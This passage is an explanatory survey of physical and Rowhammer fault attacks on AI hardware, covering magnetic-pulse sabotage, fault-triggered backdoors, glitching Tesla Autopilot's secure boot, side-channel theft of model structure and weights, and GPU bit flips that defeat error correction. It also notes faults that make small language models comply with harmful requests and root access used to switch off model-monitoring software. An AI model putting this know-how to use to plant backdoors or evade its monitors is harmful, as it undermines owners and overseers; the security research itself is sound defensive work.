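Bhasin and colleagues also examined the network's internal values to see how the wrong answers arose. In one type of fault, a few values in a late layer jumped from around −2 to more than 2,000 and outweighed all the others, so the network gave a wrong digit with complete confidence. In the other type, many activations in an earlier layer shifted by about 1 on average. In one example, this lowered the probability of the correct digit from 98% to 24%, and a wrong digit ranked first with 34%. A third disturbance changed about 300 values in the first layer very slightly, and later layers absorbed it.

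The 2026 campaign by Kučerák and colleagues used larger networks and single pulses. They searched the chip for sensitive spots in about 16,000 trials, chose one spot, and fired 256 pulses there for each combination of network and timing. In each trial, they reloaded the model and then tested it on 512 ImageNet pictures. Without a pulse, accuracy was 72% for ResNet-18, 78% for ResNet-50 and 71% for VGG-11. The table gives the percentage of pulses that led to each result.

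| Network and timing of pulse | No change | Small loss | Lasting collapse | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, while working | 57 | 0.4 | 24 | 19 |
| ResNet-50, while working | 48 | 3 | 31 | 19 |
| VGG-11, while working | 25 | 16 | 19 | 40 |
| ResNet-18, while idle | 68 | 0 | 18 | 13 |
| ResNet-50, while idle | 54 | 0 | 27 | 20 |
| VGG-11, while idle | 36 | 23 | 29 | 12 |

A collapse means that accuracy fell by more than 50 percentage points, in practice to below 5%, and stayed there until somebody reloaded the model, which restored normal accuracy every time. During a collapse, the stick kept returning answers in the normal way, so the program using it had no sign of trouble. After a crash, the stick needed its power switched off and on.

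The experiment does not give a separate rate for transient faults, because a pulse that spoils one picture out of 512 counts as "no change", and the small losses include both lasting damage and errors that disappeared by the next picture.

Pulses also caused collapses while the stick was idle with a model loaded, so a check at loading time would miss the damage. But sensitive spots were much rarer in this state. When the team fired at 2,750 random positions before the network started running, only three pulses caused a clear collapse.

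Kučerák and colleagues recorded the full outputs for 22 collapses in ResNet-50. In 12 of them, the largest scores hit the highest value the chip could represent and every picture received the same label, though that label differed from one collapse to the next, even with identical pulses. In the other ten, the scores looked normal, but the network used far fewer categories and gave the same label as the undamaged network for only about 23% of pictures. Damaged weights could explain both patterns, but so could damaged instructions or settings, such as the scale factors for 8-bit arithmetic, and the experiment could not distinguish between these causes.

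VGG-11 had more small losses than the other networks. Kučerák and colleagues suggest that its very large final layers absorb some damage, which would fit the earlier finding that a pulse in the largest part of an 8-bit VGG-11 did little harm. They have not confirmed why VGG-11 crashed often while working but rarely while idle, though they suggest that an idle chip may have less control activity for a pulse to disrupt.

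All these figures come from one stick, and the team ran no equally long series without pulses to rule out other causes. Another cause is unlikely, though, because the collapses clustered at particular places on the chip and a repeat on a second day gave almost the same result, with 10 collapses in 64 pulses both times.

### Backdoors that a fault activates

Sabotage of this kind makes a network err in ways the attacker cannot choose. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, gained control over the errors by planting a backdoor in the model in advance and triggering it with a fault, which leaves the input picture unaltered. In the OneFlip attack, by contrast, a bit flip plants the backdoor and a pattern in the picture triggers it.

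The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker studies a copy of the target board to find a fault that reliably produces one particular wrong number. For example, a pulse during a certain multiplication set one activation in the second layer to 127, the highest value in the 8-bit format.
2. The attacker plants a backdoor that makes the network give a chosen answer whenever that activation has that value. This can happen through poisoned training data or by editing the finished weights.
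3. Once a victim has installed the model, the attacker injects the fault during a computation.

Hommes and colleagues tested this on microcontrollers running networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Magnetic pulses produced the intended fault in 5.8% to 34% of attempts, and voltage glitches in 32% to nearly 100%. Whenever the fault succeeded, the network produced the attacker's answer. Without the fault, the backdoored digit networks were 97% to 99% accurate. The same single fault did not affect the accuracy of a network without a backdoor.

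Standard backdoor tests mostly search for suspicious input patterns, which this attack doesn't use. When the trigger was in the second layer, three of four tests missed the backdoor in the digit network, and all four missed it in the photograph network. One test could find the backdoor if the test itself injected the fault, but it then also rejected nearly all harmless pictures.

Doing the vulnerable step twice and comparing the results worked better. Hommes and colleagues used this method to protect the instructions that copy the picture, then fired 500 pulses at them. The check caught a fault in 21.4% of cases, and no fault got through. Two precisely timed pulses could still defeat it. Protecting the multiplications adds much more overhead, since each grows from one instruction to ten.

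The backdoor requires access to the model before the victim installs it, so it suits a dishonest supplier better than a thief. It also affects only one computation at a time. That could be enough to open a door locked by face recognition, but a single wrong answer might not affect a robot that compares many camera frames.

### How little is known about TPUs

None of these experiments was on a TPU. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier entries for physical attacks on neural networks, and the targets are microcontrollers, FPGAs and the Neural Compute Stick 2. Direct evidence on TPUs comes from radiation tests, which measure how a chip responds to random faults.

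Researchers have run several such tests on the Edge TPU, Google's small accelerator for devices. Casey (2022) described NASA tests of the Edge TPU and the Neural Compute Stick 2 for possible use in space. Bodmann, Saveriano and colleagues (2024), in *Neutrons Sensitivity of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies on EdgeAI Accelerators*, exposed the Edge TPU to neutrons while it ran models for controlling robots.

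In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) tested vision transformers, newer image models that divide a picture into patches and compare the patches with each other. They exposed the chips to a neutron beam for 266 hours, which equals about 29 million years of natural exposure at the rate they give. Their figure of 258 billion years appears to be a count of hours.

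Silent errors were far more common than crashes. Coelho and colleagues attribute this partly to the Edge TPU's control software running on a separate computer outside the beam. The buffers that feed the chip's systolic array also have no error protection. But few of the silent errors changed the predicted category. Errors were most harmful in the first step, where the model turns patches into lists of numbers. About 15% of silent errors there led to a wrong category in the smaller standard model and 20% in the larger one.

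*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a proton-beam test of Google's Trillium, a data-centre TPU. The chip's high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, was the part most sensitive to accumulated radiation. The other tests, including complete AI workloads, ran correctly up to the highest dose, equal to about 100 years of exposure in the planned orbit.

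These results suggest that TPUs tolerate random faults fairly well, but an attacker with a coil can aim at one spot and try thousands of times. The Edge TPU's unprotected buffers and the Neural Compute Stick's lasting collapses are reasons to expect that magnetic pulses would affect an Edge TPU too, though nobody appears to have published a test of this.

### Are these attacks practical?

Critics often object that laboratory attacks depend on perfect timing. Gaine and colleagues and Hommes and colleagues both altered the target's program to send a signal just before the vulnerable step, which a real device would not do. Attackers might instead time the fault by measuring the chip's power use or magnetic emissions, which follow the neural network's repeating loops. *DeepStrike* timed its glitches this way, using voltage fluctuations. Hommes and colleagues also observe that the clock-glitch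 attacks on FPGAs assume access to the hardware design and control of the internal clock. Timing matters much less for plain sabotage. Kučerák and colleagues could time their pulses only to within milliseconds, and a pulse at an idle chip also worked.

Faults are also unreliable. *BarkBeetle* (2025), which used voltage glitches against a different type of model called a decision tree, describes the technique as inherently probabilistic and limited in precision. An attacker who can keep trying may not mind. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

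$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

One of Hommes and colleagues' attacks had a success rate of $p = 0.13$ per attempt, which gives a 75% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. They measured 76%. At their lowest rate, 5.8%, the chance in ten attempts is 45%.

Crashes limit how long an attacker can continue unnoticed. If someone repeatedly injects faults into a working ResNet-50 on the Neural Compute Stick, the rates in the table imply that it will collapse before it crashes about 62% of the time. For VGG-11, the figure is 32%. Still, an owner may well treat one or two restarts as an ordinary malfunction.

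The need for a practice device is harder to assess. Another unit of a commercial device is easy to buy, and Ordoñez and Yang did not need to know the model's weights or structure, though they did have to run thousands of pictures through the accelerator and see the answers. Settings found on one unit may not work on another. Kučerák and colleagues had only one stick and do not expect its exact positions and voltages to carry over. An attacker might therefore have to repeat part of the search on the victim's device, with the case off and a coil almost touching the chip. A thief or a dishonest repairer would have time to do that, but a passer-by would not.

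## What can someone do with an edge device in their hands?

A thief, repairer or owner can often change what a device does by easier means than a magnetic pulse. The difficulty depends mainly on what the manufacturer has locked.

### Devices without locks

On an unprotected device, the model is an ordinary file on a drive or memory card. An attacker can copy it, retrain the copy on another computer so that it overlooks, say, anyone in a red jacket, and put it back. This gives far more control than a bit flip because the attacker can change every weight and test the result beforehand. The change also survives a restart. *FATCAT*, by Horvath and colleagues, mentions two variants of the attack, overwriting all of the device's software and logging in to edit the weights directly. An owner can detect the mismatch only by comparing the altered file with the original.

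Encrypted storage makes the file harder to copy or edit. *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, reports that early versions of Autopilot, the computer that runs Tesla's driver assistance, kept their files on unencrypted storage, while later versions encrypt their storage.

A debug port that the manufacturer forgot to close can give an attacker the same access as an engineer. NCC Group's *Technical Advisory* describes one on a Tesla's telematics unit, which connects the car to the mobile network. A USB socket on the outside of the unit's casing accepted debug connections, and a second flaw gave the testers root access, meaning full control of the unit's software. They tested firmware from 2025, so the problem is not confined to old products. The telematics unit is separate from the Autopilot computer, and the finding does not extend to steering or braking.

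An attacker can also feed false data into the cable between a sensor and the processor without changing the software. The attacker records what a camera sends, unplugs it, and connects a device that plays the recording back in the same format. A security system then receives pictures of an empty corridor, and its model, working correctly, detects nobody. This is harder on a moving robot, because the pictures have to change as the robot turns and brakes. The device may also have to reply when the processor sends settings to the camera.

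Published tests of this attack on a camera cable are hard to find. The closest cases concern the CAN bus, the network that carries commands between a car's components. A standard CAN message contains no proof of who sent it, so a component will act on a false message if the format is right. Vulners' *CVE-2025-6785 Tesla Model 3 Physical CAN Bus Injection* describes wires that an attacker could reach from outside the car and use to control its remote-start functions. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025091627* (2025) rates the flaw low in severity and lists a patch. *From Transients to Flips* (Mohammed and Gerdes, 2025) covers a related technique for manipulating bits on a vehicle's serial lines at the hardware level. A camera link that doesn't authenticate its data would have the same basic weakness as the CAN bus.

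### Making a start-up check pass

Secure boot is a start-up procedure in which a device runs only software signed by an approved party, so an attacker cannot simply install other software. It also protects the model if the manufacturer extends the check to the model file. The procedure begins with the boot ROM, a small program built permanently into the chip. It loads the next program and checks its digital signature, then runs the program if the signature is valid and stops if it is not. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the whole system is running.

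Forging a signature is practically impossible, but an attacker may be able to bypass the signature check with a voltage glitch. After the check, a single instruction determines whether the processor continues or stops. If the glitch makes the processor skip that instruction, it continues as if the signature were valid. A failed attempt usually just means restarting the device, so an automated set-up can try thousands of times.

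In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) used this idea against NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a system-on-chip found in earlier Autopilot computers and some Mercedes entertainment systems. They found an easier target than the signature check, a hidden loader in the boot ROM that lets NVIDIA test its chips by sending them a program over a serial cable. The chip runs this program without checking any signature. In the chips NVIDIA sells, fuses (switches that a manufacturer can set only once) disable the loader. But the boot ROM reads those fuses at every start, and a glitch at that moment made the chip act as if the loader were still enabled.

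The first success took about eight hours of automated searching. Once the team knew when to glitch, each success took less than ten seconds, and usually less than two. They could then run their own code with the chip's highest privileges, copy the entire boot ROM, extract secret keys and decrypt the next program in the start-up sequence. The team writes that leaked source code for related chips, which another attacker might not have, greatly improved their understanding.

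Each glitch affects only one start, but Bittner and colleagues suggest that an attacker could solder a small implant to the board to repeat it every time the device starts, as hobbyists have done with the Nintendo Switch console. They also suggest that altered software could change how a self-driving car reacts to people in its path. Their experiments used only a developer kit, a board that NVIDIA sells to engineers, with no car or driving model attached. NVIDIA reproduced the attack and told them that all its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures.

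A team from the Technical University of Berlin later attacked a real driving computer, a third-generation Tesla Autopilot unit taken from a recent car, and presented the results in December 2023 (Keysight's *Security Highlight*, 2024). According to their summary, Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, they obtained root access, program code, user data, and a key that identifies the individual unit to Tesla's servers. They also recovered a deleted video with location data, and the tools for the attack cost about €600 (Hackread's *Researchers Crack Tesla Autopilot with 'Elon Mode,' Access Critical Data*).

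Kühnapfel and colleagues then repeated the attack on the fourth generation. This chip stores only a hash, or short fingerprint, of Tesla's root certificate, on which all the signature checks depend. Each time it starts, the chip loads the full certificate from a separate memory chip and checks it against the hash. The researchers replaced the certificate with their own and glitched the comparison so that the chip accepted it. All the later checks ran normally but relied on the new certificate, so they accepted software signed by the researchers.

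The attack succeeded in 292 of 60,083 attempts, or about one in 206. At 33 attempts per second, that is about one success every six seconds. These figures come from a single chip. Kühnapfel and colleagues had to remove more components from the board than before, but they found no new countermeasures against glitching.

They list the key that encrypts the driving model's weights among the secrets that can be extracted. Tesla's design keeps the decrypted weights inside the accelerator's protected memory, but the key appears in the memory of another processor on the chip. The chip's root keys seemed to be safe.

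The team demonstrated access to software and data, but neither presentation lists a demonstration of altered driving. Hackread reports that the team found a hidden setting, nicknamed "Elon mode", that lets the car drive without the driver's supervision, and that an attacker might be able to disable safety features. This is plausible because the Autopilot computer is connected to the steering and brakes. Hackread also cites the German news magazine *Der Spiegel*, which considered attacks on strangers' parked cars unlikely because the method requires a laboratory.

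### Reading out the model

An attacker who wants to cause a particular error, not just a crash, needs to know the model. The gradient search that finds the most harmful bits to flip runs on a copy of the weights. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to find the critical bits in driver-assistance networks. An attacker can also use a copy to look for misleading inputs without alerting the owner. Knowing the model also helps with timing a glitch, because the right moment depends on which layer the chip is computing.

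Even if the manufacturer has encrypted the model file, an attacker may still be able to work out its contents from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The currents in a chip change with the operations it performs and the numbers it processes, and a probe just above the chip can pick up the resulting fields. Engineers call this a side channel. It reveals information without disturbing the computation.

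*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) used a side channel to read a neural network's hyperparameters from Google's Edge TPU. These settings describe the network's structure: the type and size of each layer, the number of filters, how far each filter moves at a time, and the activation function that follows. They do not include the weights.

A layer can have any of 5,530 combinations of settings on this chip. A network with 28 layers therefore has $5530^{28}$ possible structures, far too many to compare with a measurement. Kurian and colleagues avoided this problem by working through the network one layer at a time:

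1. They recorded the chip's emissions while it ran the unknown network.
2. They ran the possible versions of the first layer on the chip and recorded the emissions of each.
3. They chose the version whose recording best matched the first part of the unknown network's.
4. They kept that layer fixed and did the same for the next one.

This reduces the work to $28 \times 5530$, or about 155,000 comparisons. Each layer took about three hours. At that rate, a 28-layer network would take three and a half days, and the largest network tested, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

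Across 18 networks, the researchers identified 99.91% of the settings correctly on average. The errors were small. In one network, they read a layer with 965 neurons as having 963. The percentage refers only to the settings, and an attacker would still have to train the copy or obtain the weights another way. NC State's announcement, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, describes the result as recreating a model with 99.91% accuracy, which could give the impression that the copy made the same decisions as the original.

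The method also assumes considerable access to the device. Kurian and colleagues removed the cooling fan and heat sink, ran their own models on the board, and programmed it to signal the start of each computation. For networks whose layers branch and rejoin, they sometimes had to set some of the victim's weights to zero to learn which layers were connected. A locked-down product would prevent much of this, although an attacker could record the comparison signals on a second, unlocked unit.

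Weights are much slower to extract. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered them from two of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. A chip computes a weighted sum in steps,

$$s_i = s_{i-1} + w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is an input and $w_i$ the unknown weight. If the attacker knows the input and the previous sum, an 8-bit weight leaves only 256 possible values for $s_i$. The attacker predicts the emissions for each of these over many different inputs, and the weight whose predictions fit the measurements best is probably the right one. The result gives the next "previous sum", so the attacker can continue with the next weight.

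Collecting and preparing the measurements took about two days on the Orin Nano and up to 12 days on the older Jetson Nano. Recovering each weight then took five or six minutes. At five minutes each, one computer would need about nine and a half years to recover a million weights, but a hundred computers would need only about five weeks. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem and advised users to prevent physical access, but this is nearly impossible for the owner of a delivery robot.

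An attacker may not need all the weights. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often adapt a public model by changing only a small subset of its weights, so only that subset is secret. The paper also extends weight extraction to Tensor Cores, the specialised units that most large models now use on NVIDIA's GPUs. In an exploratory test, a desktop GPU's emissions revealed some information about a language model from a metre away, through glass.

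A model's input can leak too. Pankner, Gnad and colleagues measured the Edge TPU's emissions to recover it, which is a concern for devices that handle faces or medical images.

*No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the NC State group, proposes a defence for the Edge TPU's weights. The developer trains several interchangeable versions of each layer, and the device picks one at random for every computation, so the attacker's measurements mix several different weights. When the versions differed enough, leakage from most of the network fell below the usual detection threshold, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. However, each added version increases the model's size and running time, and the defence assumes that the attacker already knows the network's structure.

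### Corrupting the model on a locked device

In November 2026, Horvath and colleagues reported in *FATCAT* what an attacker can do when all the easier attacks are blocked. They assume a device that starts only approved software, protects the model file from changes, has no open debug ports and encrypts its DRAM. The attacker has no login and alters nothing on the drive, but can remove the heatsink and fire magnetic pulses at the memory or its connection to the chip. In one scenario, a robot arm works beside people at a sorting station, and a repairer has a few minutes alone with its computer.

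The test used a Jetson Orin Nano that controlled a six-jointed robot arm. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, received pictures from two cameras, the arm's position, and the instruction to pick up a red cube and put it in a box. From these it produced a plan of 50 small movements, and the robot requested a new plan about every 0.6 seconds.

SmolVLA produces a plan in three stages. It turns each camera picture into numbers, combines these with the instruction and the arm's position, and then refines random movements into a plan in ten steps. After each pulse, the researchers recomputed the plan from the same data without a fault and compared the two plans. The table gives the percentage of pulses with each result.

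| Stage under attack | Invalid numbers | Plausible wrong plan | Erratic plan | Small change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing a camera picture | 17.5 | 7.2 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| Combining pictures, instruction and position | 16.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 13.5 |
| Last refinement steps | 24.8 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 12.1 |

A small change means every joint stayed within 10 degrees of the correct plan. Plausible wrong plans differed from it by at least 10 degrees but were smooth and stayed within the joints' limits. Erratic plans broke those limits or contained sudden jumps. In all three rows, more than half of the pulses changed nothing.

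The robot's standard software stops when a plan contains an invalid number (NaN). This check caught every fault in the first column but missed wrong plans made of ordinary numbers. In the first runs on the two earlier stages, 5% to 10% of the pulses produced plausible but wrong plans, typically off by 21 to 26 degrees and at most by 73.

The most dangerous movements were rarer. About 0.2% of the pulses during the combining stage changed the plan by 100 degrees or more, and the arm carried out such a plan in less than a second. In one recorded case, the arm rose and lunged towards a hand reaching into the box. In another, it hit the mechanical stop of its shoulder joint. The faults were transient, so the following plans were normal and brought the arm back within about two seconds.

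To test persistent faults, the team fired single pulses while the computer was loading the part of the model that produces the movements, over 163 start-ups. About 17% of the start-ups left damaged weights in memory. Of these, 59% led to invalid numbers and 33% to erratic plans that were off by 106 to 192 degrees, while the rest had little effect. In one case, weights that had all been smaller than 0.05 became numbers such as −7,756 and 3,672. The arm then moved dangerously in plan after plan until somebody shut the robot down.

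None of the persistent faults produced a plausible wrong plan. Those that got past the NaN check caused sudden jumps in every plan during the episodes with the moving arm, so a simple limit on how far a joint may move between two steps would probably have stopped them. That limit would not catch the smooth but wrong plans that some transient faults produced, though each lasted only until the next plan arrived.

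Horvath and colleagues also found that such faults can make small language models comply with harmful requests that they would normally refuse.

The Jetson's encrypted DRAM did not prevent any of this. Encryption stops somebody who taps the memory connection from reading the weights or inserting chosen values, but it does not detect changes to the data. The Jetson encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. If a pulse damages even one bit of an encrypted block, the whole block decrypts to random bytes, and the chip uses them as if they were correct. An integrity check would detect the damage by comparing the data with a stored code, but these computers do not have one for their DRAM.

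Encryption can even make the damage larger. Sixteen bytes hold eight weights in the 16-bit format this model uses, so one wrong bit can replace eight weights with random numbers, many of them far outside the normal range. On the other hand, large errors are also easier to notice. A random number in this format has a 1 in 32 chance of being infinity or NaN, so the chance that a damaged block contains at least one is

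$$1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^8 \approx 22\%$$

Horvath and colleagues expect that without encryption, faults would produce fewer invalid numbers, so more faults would pass the robot's check. They leave open whether the attack as a whole would be easier.

These experiments differed from an attack on a product in several ways. The team used developer kits rather than locked-down devices, and logged in to run the tests and measure the results, though the attack itself did not require a login. They had to remove the heatsink and cool the chip with a fan, which would be hard to do unnoticed on a working robot. The models were small and public, so the researchers could study copies in advance. With a secret model, an attacker would have to find the sensitive parts by trial and error on the device itself, which the team did not test. The team confirmed that a pulse generator from a set-up costing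 under $1,000 can cause faults on the same board, but they used a different generator to get the robot arm results.

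## Can GPU memory be corrupted by software alone?

A program can flip bits in the memory of some GPUs just by reading that memory in an unusual way, a method called Rowhammer. The attacker needs permission to run programs on the machine, but doesn't need physical access or equipment such as a coil or laser. In 2025, researchers used Rowhammer to ruin image classifiers on an NVIDIA workstation card. In 2026, they used it to take over computers, including one with the error correction that NVIDIA had recommended as a defence. The affected cards are all from NVIDIA's Ampere generation and use GDDR6 memory.

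### How reading one row changes another

DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks over time, so the memory regularly refreshes every row by reading its contents and writing them back. GDDR6 refreshes each row at least once every 32 milliseconds.

The chip must activate a whole row to read any part of it, and each activation makes a little charge leak from the rows beside it. One activation does no harm, but if a program activates the same row thousands of times before its neighbours' next refresh, a weak cell in one of them may lose so much charge that the chip reads the wrong value. The refresh then writes that value back, and the error stays until a program stores new data there.

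Flipping bits this way has become easier as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, cite measurements of about 139,000 activations for a first flip in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones. On a GDDR6 card, they needed about 13,000 activations when they hammered a row on one side of the weak cell, and 8,500 when they hammered rows on both sides.

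Modern memory chips have a built-in defence called target row refresh. The chip detects rows that are accessed unusually often and refreshes their neighbours before they leak enough charge to flip a bit. However, it can track only a few rows at a time. An attacker can therefore read many other rows as decoys, so that the chip refreshes the decoys' neighbours instead of the row under attack.

The attacker needs enough decoys to defeat the defence, but the memory can perform only so many activations between refreshes, and every activation of a decoy leaves one fewer for the row next to the target. If the attacker uses too many decoys, the target's charge survives until its next refresh.

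GPUs posed two further problems. NVIDIA does not reveal which memory addresses belong to which row, and GPU memory takes about five times as long as a normal computer's memory to respond to a single request. Researchers worked out the layout from small differences in reading time and made up for the delay by sending many requests in parallel, which GPUs are built to do.

### The first flips in a GPU

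In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of memory. They hammered four of its memory banks (blocks of rows that share one buffer) and found eight flips. According to Hu and colleagues, this took about 30 hours.

The eight bit flips that Lin and colleagues produced were enough to ruin a neural network's accuracy. They ran five image classifiers with 16-bit weights and placed a weight so that a flip hit its top exponent bit, where it does the most damage. A single flip lowered accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, depending on the model. In the example on their project page, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%.

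The direction of the flips also favours an attacker. Damaging exponent flips usually change a 0 to a 1, as did 347 of the 379 flips in Hu and colleagues' later test of an A6000.

The attack on the classifiers required a shared GPU with error correction turned off. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, as customers of some cloud services do, and both kept data in its memory. Only certain memory cells are weak, and the attacker can't choose which, so the attacker also had to get the victim's weights stored in those cells. Finding the weak cells is easier, since the attacker can hammer their own program's memory and see what changes.

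### From one flipped bit to the whole machine

Three teams presented a more serious attack in 2026. They flipped a bit in a page table instead of a weight. Each program on a GPU has its own set of addresses, which the page table translates into real locations in the card's memory. This keeps one program out of another's data, because none of its addresses lead there.

The page tables are in the GPU's ordinary memory, so Rowhammer can reach them. The attacker arranges for one of their own page tables to occupy a row with a weak cell, then hammers the neighbouring rows. If a bit flips in the right part of an entry, the entry points to a different location, where the attacker has arranged for another of their page tables to be. They can now edit that second table as ordinary data and give themselves access to any location in the GPU's memory.

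From there the attacker can reach the computer's main memory, because each entry also records whether a location is on the graphics card or in main memory, and the attacker can change that too. Over 100 trials, Hu and colleagues took 63 seconds on average to read and write main memory this way. That excludes the search for a suitable flip, which took much longer because only about 9% of the flips they found were usable.

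Their survey also showed that the original A6000 was not unusual in being vulnerable. Of 17 cards of this model, 16 had flips, with between 233 and 4,051 per gigabyte hammered. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues extended the attack to the GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and also gained root access to the computer. Tom's Hardware reports totals of 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000 for their attack.

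Neither attack reaches main memory if the computer's IOMMU is on. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can use. But Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the default BIOS settings leave it off.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from the same University of Toronto group as *GPUHammer*, describes an attack that gets past the IOMMU as well. The IOMMU has to leave open a small area of main memory where the GPU exchanges messages with its driver, the software that controls it. The driver runs with the operating system's highest privileges, and it used numbers from those messages without checking that they were valid. An attacker who controlled the GPU's memory could forge a message that made the driver write outside its own area, and from there gain root access. The team had to assume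 that the attacker could learn certain addresses in the operating system by other means.

For an AI system, this is much worse than lost accuracy. After one usable flip, the attacker can set any weight to any value, regardless of where the memory's weak cells are. Installing a chosen backdoor would otherwise require flips in exactly the right places, but now the attacker can write the needed weights directly. The attacker can also copy the model, or use root access to switch off the software that monitors it. Because the victim's data no longer has to share a card with the attacker's, even a single-user workstation is at risk if its user runs one malicious program.

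*GPUBreach* also includes an attack that leaves the weights untouched, so comparing them with the original file would not reveal it. GPUs run their multiplications with NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, whose instructions are in the card's memory while a model runs. Lin and colleagues replaced one of the library's 5,436 branch instructions, which choose between two paths in a program, with an instruction that does nothing. The accuracy of all five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The classifiers still returned valid categories, and their running time changed by less than 7%.

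### What error correction can repair

All of these attacks assumed that error correction was off. An error-correcting code (ECC) stores check bits with the data, calculated so that only some combinations of the two are valid. When a bit flips, the combination becomes invalid and the memory controller detects the error.

NVIDIA has not published its code, but the Toronto group inferred from the cards' behaviour that each block of 16 bytes, or 128 bits, has one byte of check bits. The usual type of code for this purpose aims to keep any two valid combinations at least four flips apart, which gives three cases:

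- After one flip, the correct combination is one flip away and every other valid one is at least three away. The controller picks the nearest and repairs the error.
- After two flips, the correct combination is two flips away, but a wrong one may be just as close. The controller can tell that something is wrong but not what to repair, so it reports an uncorrectable error.
- After three flips, a wrong combination may be only one flip away. The controller then "repairs" the block by flipping a fourth bit, and passes on the wrong data as if it were correct.

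Eight check bits are one too few to correct every single-bit flip and detect every double flip in 128 bits of data. If the inferred layout is right, some double flips must also go undetected.

Error correction was ample protection against the early attacks, which produced only tens to hundreds of bit flips per gigabyte, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. With so few flips, two would rarely occur in the same 16 bytes.

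### GPUThor

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) changed that with an attack that produces far more bit flips. The team noticed that earlier GPU attacks activated each decoy row as often as the row next to the target. Attempts to favour one row had failed because GPUs tend to merge repeated requests for the same row. The team found a way around the merging and a better estimate of when the chip's defence acts.

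GPUThor could then activate the hammered row up to 110,000 times per refresh period, 6.6 times as many as the 2025 attack, *GPUHammer*. By that ratio, GPUHammer managed about 17,000. The weakest cells on the four cards tested flipped at between 12,300 and 15,800 activations, so GPUHammer had barely enough to flip those cells, while GPUThor had enough to flip many ordinary ones.

The table shows what the team found after hammering four banks of each card for 24 hours per bank with error correction off. The per-gigabyte figures are scaled up from those banks.

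| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Blocks with two flips | Blocks with three flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 23,500 times as many bit flips compares GPUThor on an A5000 with the 2025 method on an A6000. When the team ran both methods on the same cards, GPUThor produced 143 to 2,602 times as many flips.

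The 387 double flips are about what chance would produce. If $n$ flips fall at random among $N$ blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is roughly

$$\frac{n^2}{2N}$$

On the A5000, GPUThor caused 94,389 flips across about 16.8 million blocks, for which the formula gives 266 double flips (two in the same block). The older method caused 658 flips on the same card, for which the formula gives 0.01 double flips. The number of double flips grows with the square of the total number of flips, so an error-correcting code that is very reliable against a weak attack can fail quickly against a stronger one.

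More flips also speed up the takeover of an unprotected machine. The takeover, including the search for a suitable flip, took almost 22 hours on the A6000 with the 2025 method and about a minute on each of the four cards with GPUThor.

### Attacks with error correction on

Lin and colleagues could turn on error correction only on their own A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not offer the option. In four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 double flips that the card detected and one triple flip that it wrongly repaired.

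Even detected errors do harm, because one uncorrectable error on these cards stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset. The attack caused about one such error an hour. Since a cloud machine typically takes about 20 minutes to recover, the team estimates that a sustained attack would make it unusable for about five and a half hours a day. The card also marked itself as defective after the ninth such error in one bank, which the attack caused in less than 18 hours. A dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

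The single triple-bit flip was enough to gain root access, even with the IOMMU enabled. The card logged it as an ordinary corrected error and kept running, so the attacker could proceed as in GPUBreach.

An attacker could also use some of the detected errors. After an uncorrectable error, the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs, and in that time they can still use the corrupted data. Of the 94 double flips, 26 were in a suitable position. With everything prepared in advance, the attacker gains root access in less than a millisecond and keeps it after the GPU crashes. This version of the attack works only with the IOMMU off.

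These attacks took much more effort than those on unprotected cards. The search for usable flips took four days, though the final step took under two minutes. The stronger version also depends on a kind of flip that the team saw once in four banks of one card. Triple flips might be more common on the A5000, but nobody has tested that card with error correction on. Error correction still lengthens an attack from a minute to several days and makes it likely to leave a trail of errors and crashes.

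### Which GPUs showed no flips

GPUThor failed on every other card the team tried, including the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X memory), several newer cards with GDDR6, and the A30, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Hu and colleagues also found no bit flips on eight RTX 6000 cards from the newer Ada generation.

The age of the design does not fully explain the difference, because the A10 and a laptop RTX 3080 use the same processor designs as the vulnerable cards and also had no bit flips. Their memory chips may have a different built-in defence. The team hammered only one gigabyte on each of these cards, using an attack developed for the vulnerable models, so another method might still succeed.

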